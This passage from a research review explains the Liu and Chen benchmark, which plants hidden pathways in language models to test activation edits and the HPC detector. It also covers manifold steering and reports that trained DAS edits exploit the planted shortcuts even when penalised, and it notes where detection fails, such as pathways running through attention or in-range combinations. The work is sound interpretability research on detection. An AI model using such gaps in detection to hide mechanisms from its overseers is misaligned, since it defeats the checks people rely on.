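Among successful edits, a small distance can be a bad sign. Liu and Chen offer a plausible reason: a small change to the activation can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas an edit that works through the model's own computation often has to move the activation further.

When failed edits were included, the nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding edits whose result came mostly from a planted pathway. Pathway use is therefore generally more likely when the distance is large. But researchers draw conclusions from the edits that worked, and among those, the distance doesn't help identify which ones relied on the pathway.

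An edit with zero distance at the edited site may still produce unnatural activations in later layers. Full replacement inserts an activation that the model produced on one sentence, but later layers combine it with activations from the other tokens in a different sentence, and that combination may never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

### Testing the computation after the edit

A better test looks at what happens in later layers. Liu and Chen call theirs Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It needs no labels and works as follows:

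1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, record the range of values that every feed-forward neuron after the edited layer takes at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Make the edit and note the model's answer and logit difference.
3. Make the same edit again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected values from the one before.
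4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears.

If $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference in favour of the model's answer and $\text{LD}_{\text{clamped}}$ is its value in the restricted run, the score is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; \text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical LD on ordinary prompts}}.$$

Suppose an edit gives a logit difference of 4, the restricted run gives 1, and ordinary prompts typically give 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so values outside the natural ranges contributed as much to the logit difference as an ordinary prompt typically produces in total. A departure that has no effect on later layers scores zero, however large it is.

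HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways in all four models. The result for silent pathways is partly circular, because a silent unit's natural range is zero, and forcing it to zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen treat all three types as sanity checks because they built each to push single neurons out of range.

The in-range pathways are a harder test because, as in the disc example, every value is acceptable on its own and only the combination is unnatural. HPC mostly failed this test, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant of HPC first projects each layer's activation onto the flat surface through its nearest natural neighbours. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen, but on the gender task the variant scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in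 GPT-2.

Individual results in this benchmark can be unstable. When the researchers reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one score changed by 0.21. Averages over many configurations are more reliable.

### Trained edits look for shortcuts

DAS used the planted pathways heavily when it trained on a model that contained them. The table gives the share of its successes in which a pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference, across the three pathway types that push neurons out of range.

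| Model | Gender | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen attribute the low share for verb agreement in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal, which makes a shortcut less useful to the optimiser. DAS used in-range pathways less often, in 6–38% of its successes.

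They also trained a restricted DAS that could not use the 32 directions with the most natural variation or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples with these three types of pathway. In 76–100% of those successes, the effect came mostly from the planted units.

Unlike Grant and colleagues' penalty, the one used in GPT-2 applies to unnatural activity in the layers after the edit. It largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS. On the gender task, the pathways' share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem for the restricted DAS, whose remaining successes on that task still came almost entirely from the pathways. Apparently, an optimiser that can't reach the model's own mechanism will use a shortcut even when the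 shortcut is penalised.

### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen measured the share of successful edits in unmodified models that had an HPC above 1. It was at most 0.8% in every model and task for full replacement, steering with average differences, and ordinary DAS. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ran a restricted version of DAS that excluded only the most variable direction and the ordinary DAS direction. None of its 2,232 successful edits had an HPC above 1, so it probably found more of the genuine signal in the remaining directions.

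Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on verb agreement exceeding the threshold when one or four of the most variable directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). All of these were at the final token, where ordinary DAS had only 2 such cases in 808 successes. The neurons are active on ordinary prompts, but the edits drove them outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and forcing neurons into range can itself disturb later layers.

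The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that take single neurons outside their ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of the others. HPC also examines only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it can't detect a pathway that runs through attention or another token.

Planted pathways are useful for testing detectors, because a method that misses a known pathway can't be relied on to check an edit in a model where nobody knows what to look for. Planted pathways can't show how common hidden pathways are, because the researchers chose how many to plant and made them strong enough to change answers. "Silent" also means only that a unit doesn't respond to the benchmark's sentences. A real unit that never responds to sentences about kings and keys may have an ordinary function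 on other text, and an edit that activates it would be misleading about these sentences even though the unit is a normal part of the model.

### Following the curve

A researcher can build edits from natural activations instead of measuring how far an edit strays from them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) does this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" It averages the activations for each answer and fits a smooth curve through the seven averages, which forms a loop with the days in order. Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday follows this loop, while ordinary steering moves in a straight line across the middle, where natural activations are rare.

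Along the loop, the model's preferred answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while along the straight line it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities and measured how far the outputs along each route strayed from it. Outputs from manifold steering, which follows the loop, strayed 2.8 times less on average over weekdays, months, letters and ages.

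Part of this advantage comes from how the edit is constructed. At layer 28 of 32, the edit replaces the model's activation with a point on the loop, which passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. Inserting the average "Tuesday" activation this late should produce "Tuesday", much as full replacement would.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more informative test in the opposite direction. They started from the curve of natural outputs and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce them, without using the loop in the search. The resulting activations followed the loop better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. For ages the fit was much looser, at 0.47 against 0.24. The search was limited to the 32 directions in which the activations vary most, which also favoured natural solutions.

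Fitting the curve required knowing the order of the days, and the concept was also the model's next word. It isn't clear what the corresponding curve would be for refusal or sycophancy. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) partly removes the need to know the order by learning the curved set from activations without labels.

Wurgaft and colleagues also propose natural curves as a remedy for maps that can match any network to any algorithm. Fitting the curve before making any edit removes much of an optimiser's freedom. But requiring natural activations isn't enough by itself, since a lookup table could return a natural activation that gives the desired answer. Their measure of naturalness also covers only the outputs, so an edit that used a hidden pathway to produce ordinary-looking probabilities would score well.
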